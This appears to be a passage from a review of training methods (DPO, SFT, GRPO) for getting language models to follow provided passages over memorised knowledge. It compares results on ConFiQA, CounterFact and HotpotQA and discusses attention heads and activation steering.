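DPO comes first and GRPO last, whereas reinforcement learning did best in NoisyInstruct. But the recipes differ in much more than the algorithm. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs for three passes, and SFT on 1,500 examples for two. The two GRPO runs in the table used ordinary questions with correct passages, and their rewards didn't depend on following a passage that contradicted the model's memory. They did improve what they rewarded, raising overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.56 on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions. Even SFT on data without contradictions raised the score in the table somewhat, so the contradictions account for about 4.4 points of the 6.3-point gain.

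The results also depend heavily on the test. On ConFiQA, which is built like DPO's training data, DPO raised the same model's score from 58.6% to 96.4%. This gain is about four times its gain on CounterFact. Training on the KAFT-like mixture, without DPO's pairs, gave a score of 90.4% on ConFiQA, but this figure is based on only 52 answers.

One GRPO run rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer instead of the one it remembered, but the score rose by only 0.8 points. The advantage formula may explain why. It compares the rewards for different attempts at the same question, and on 61.3% of the training questions all eight attempts received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this with a short round of SFT on 200 examples, which made the passage's answer appear more often. However, the share of questions with identical rewards stayed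 at about 62%, and the GRPO training that followed added only 0.1 points. They note that other researchers have improved the use of evidence with rewards that target it directly, so the result applies to these recipes and not to GRPO in general.

In the audit, the researchers also found that, of the eight attention heads that mattered most for following a passage, seven or eight were the same before and after training in every model they examined at this size. They then found a direction in the untrained model's activations that separates answers based on the passage from answers based on the model's memory. Shifting the activations along this direction recovered 35% of DPO's gain without any training. Like the comparison of base and tuned models by Pandere and colleagues, this suggests that training mostly changes how strongly a model uses an ability it already has. If the ability to ignore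 distractors works in the same way, the choice of training method may matter less than whether the data contain examples that require that ability.

The ranking of training methods can change between models even when the task and data stay the same. In the experiments with user opinions, DPO was extremely effective for Gemma 2 2B but did worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To compare methods for handling distractors on equal terms, researchers could sample eight attempts at each noisy prompt from one checkpoint. SFT would train on the correct attempts and DPO on pairs of one correct and one misled attempt, while GRPO would use the same prompts and the same amount of compute. None of these studies made this comparison.

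A high score in the audit could even mean that a model resists distractors poorly, because a model that accepted every passage would score 100% and hard negatives would easily mislead it.
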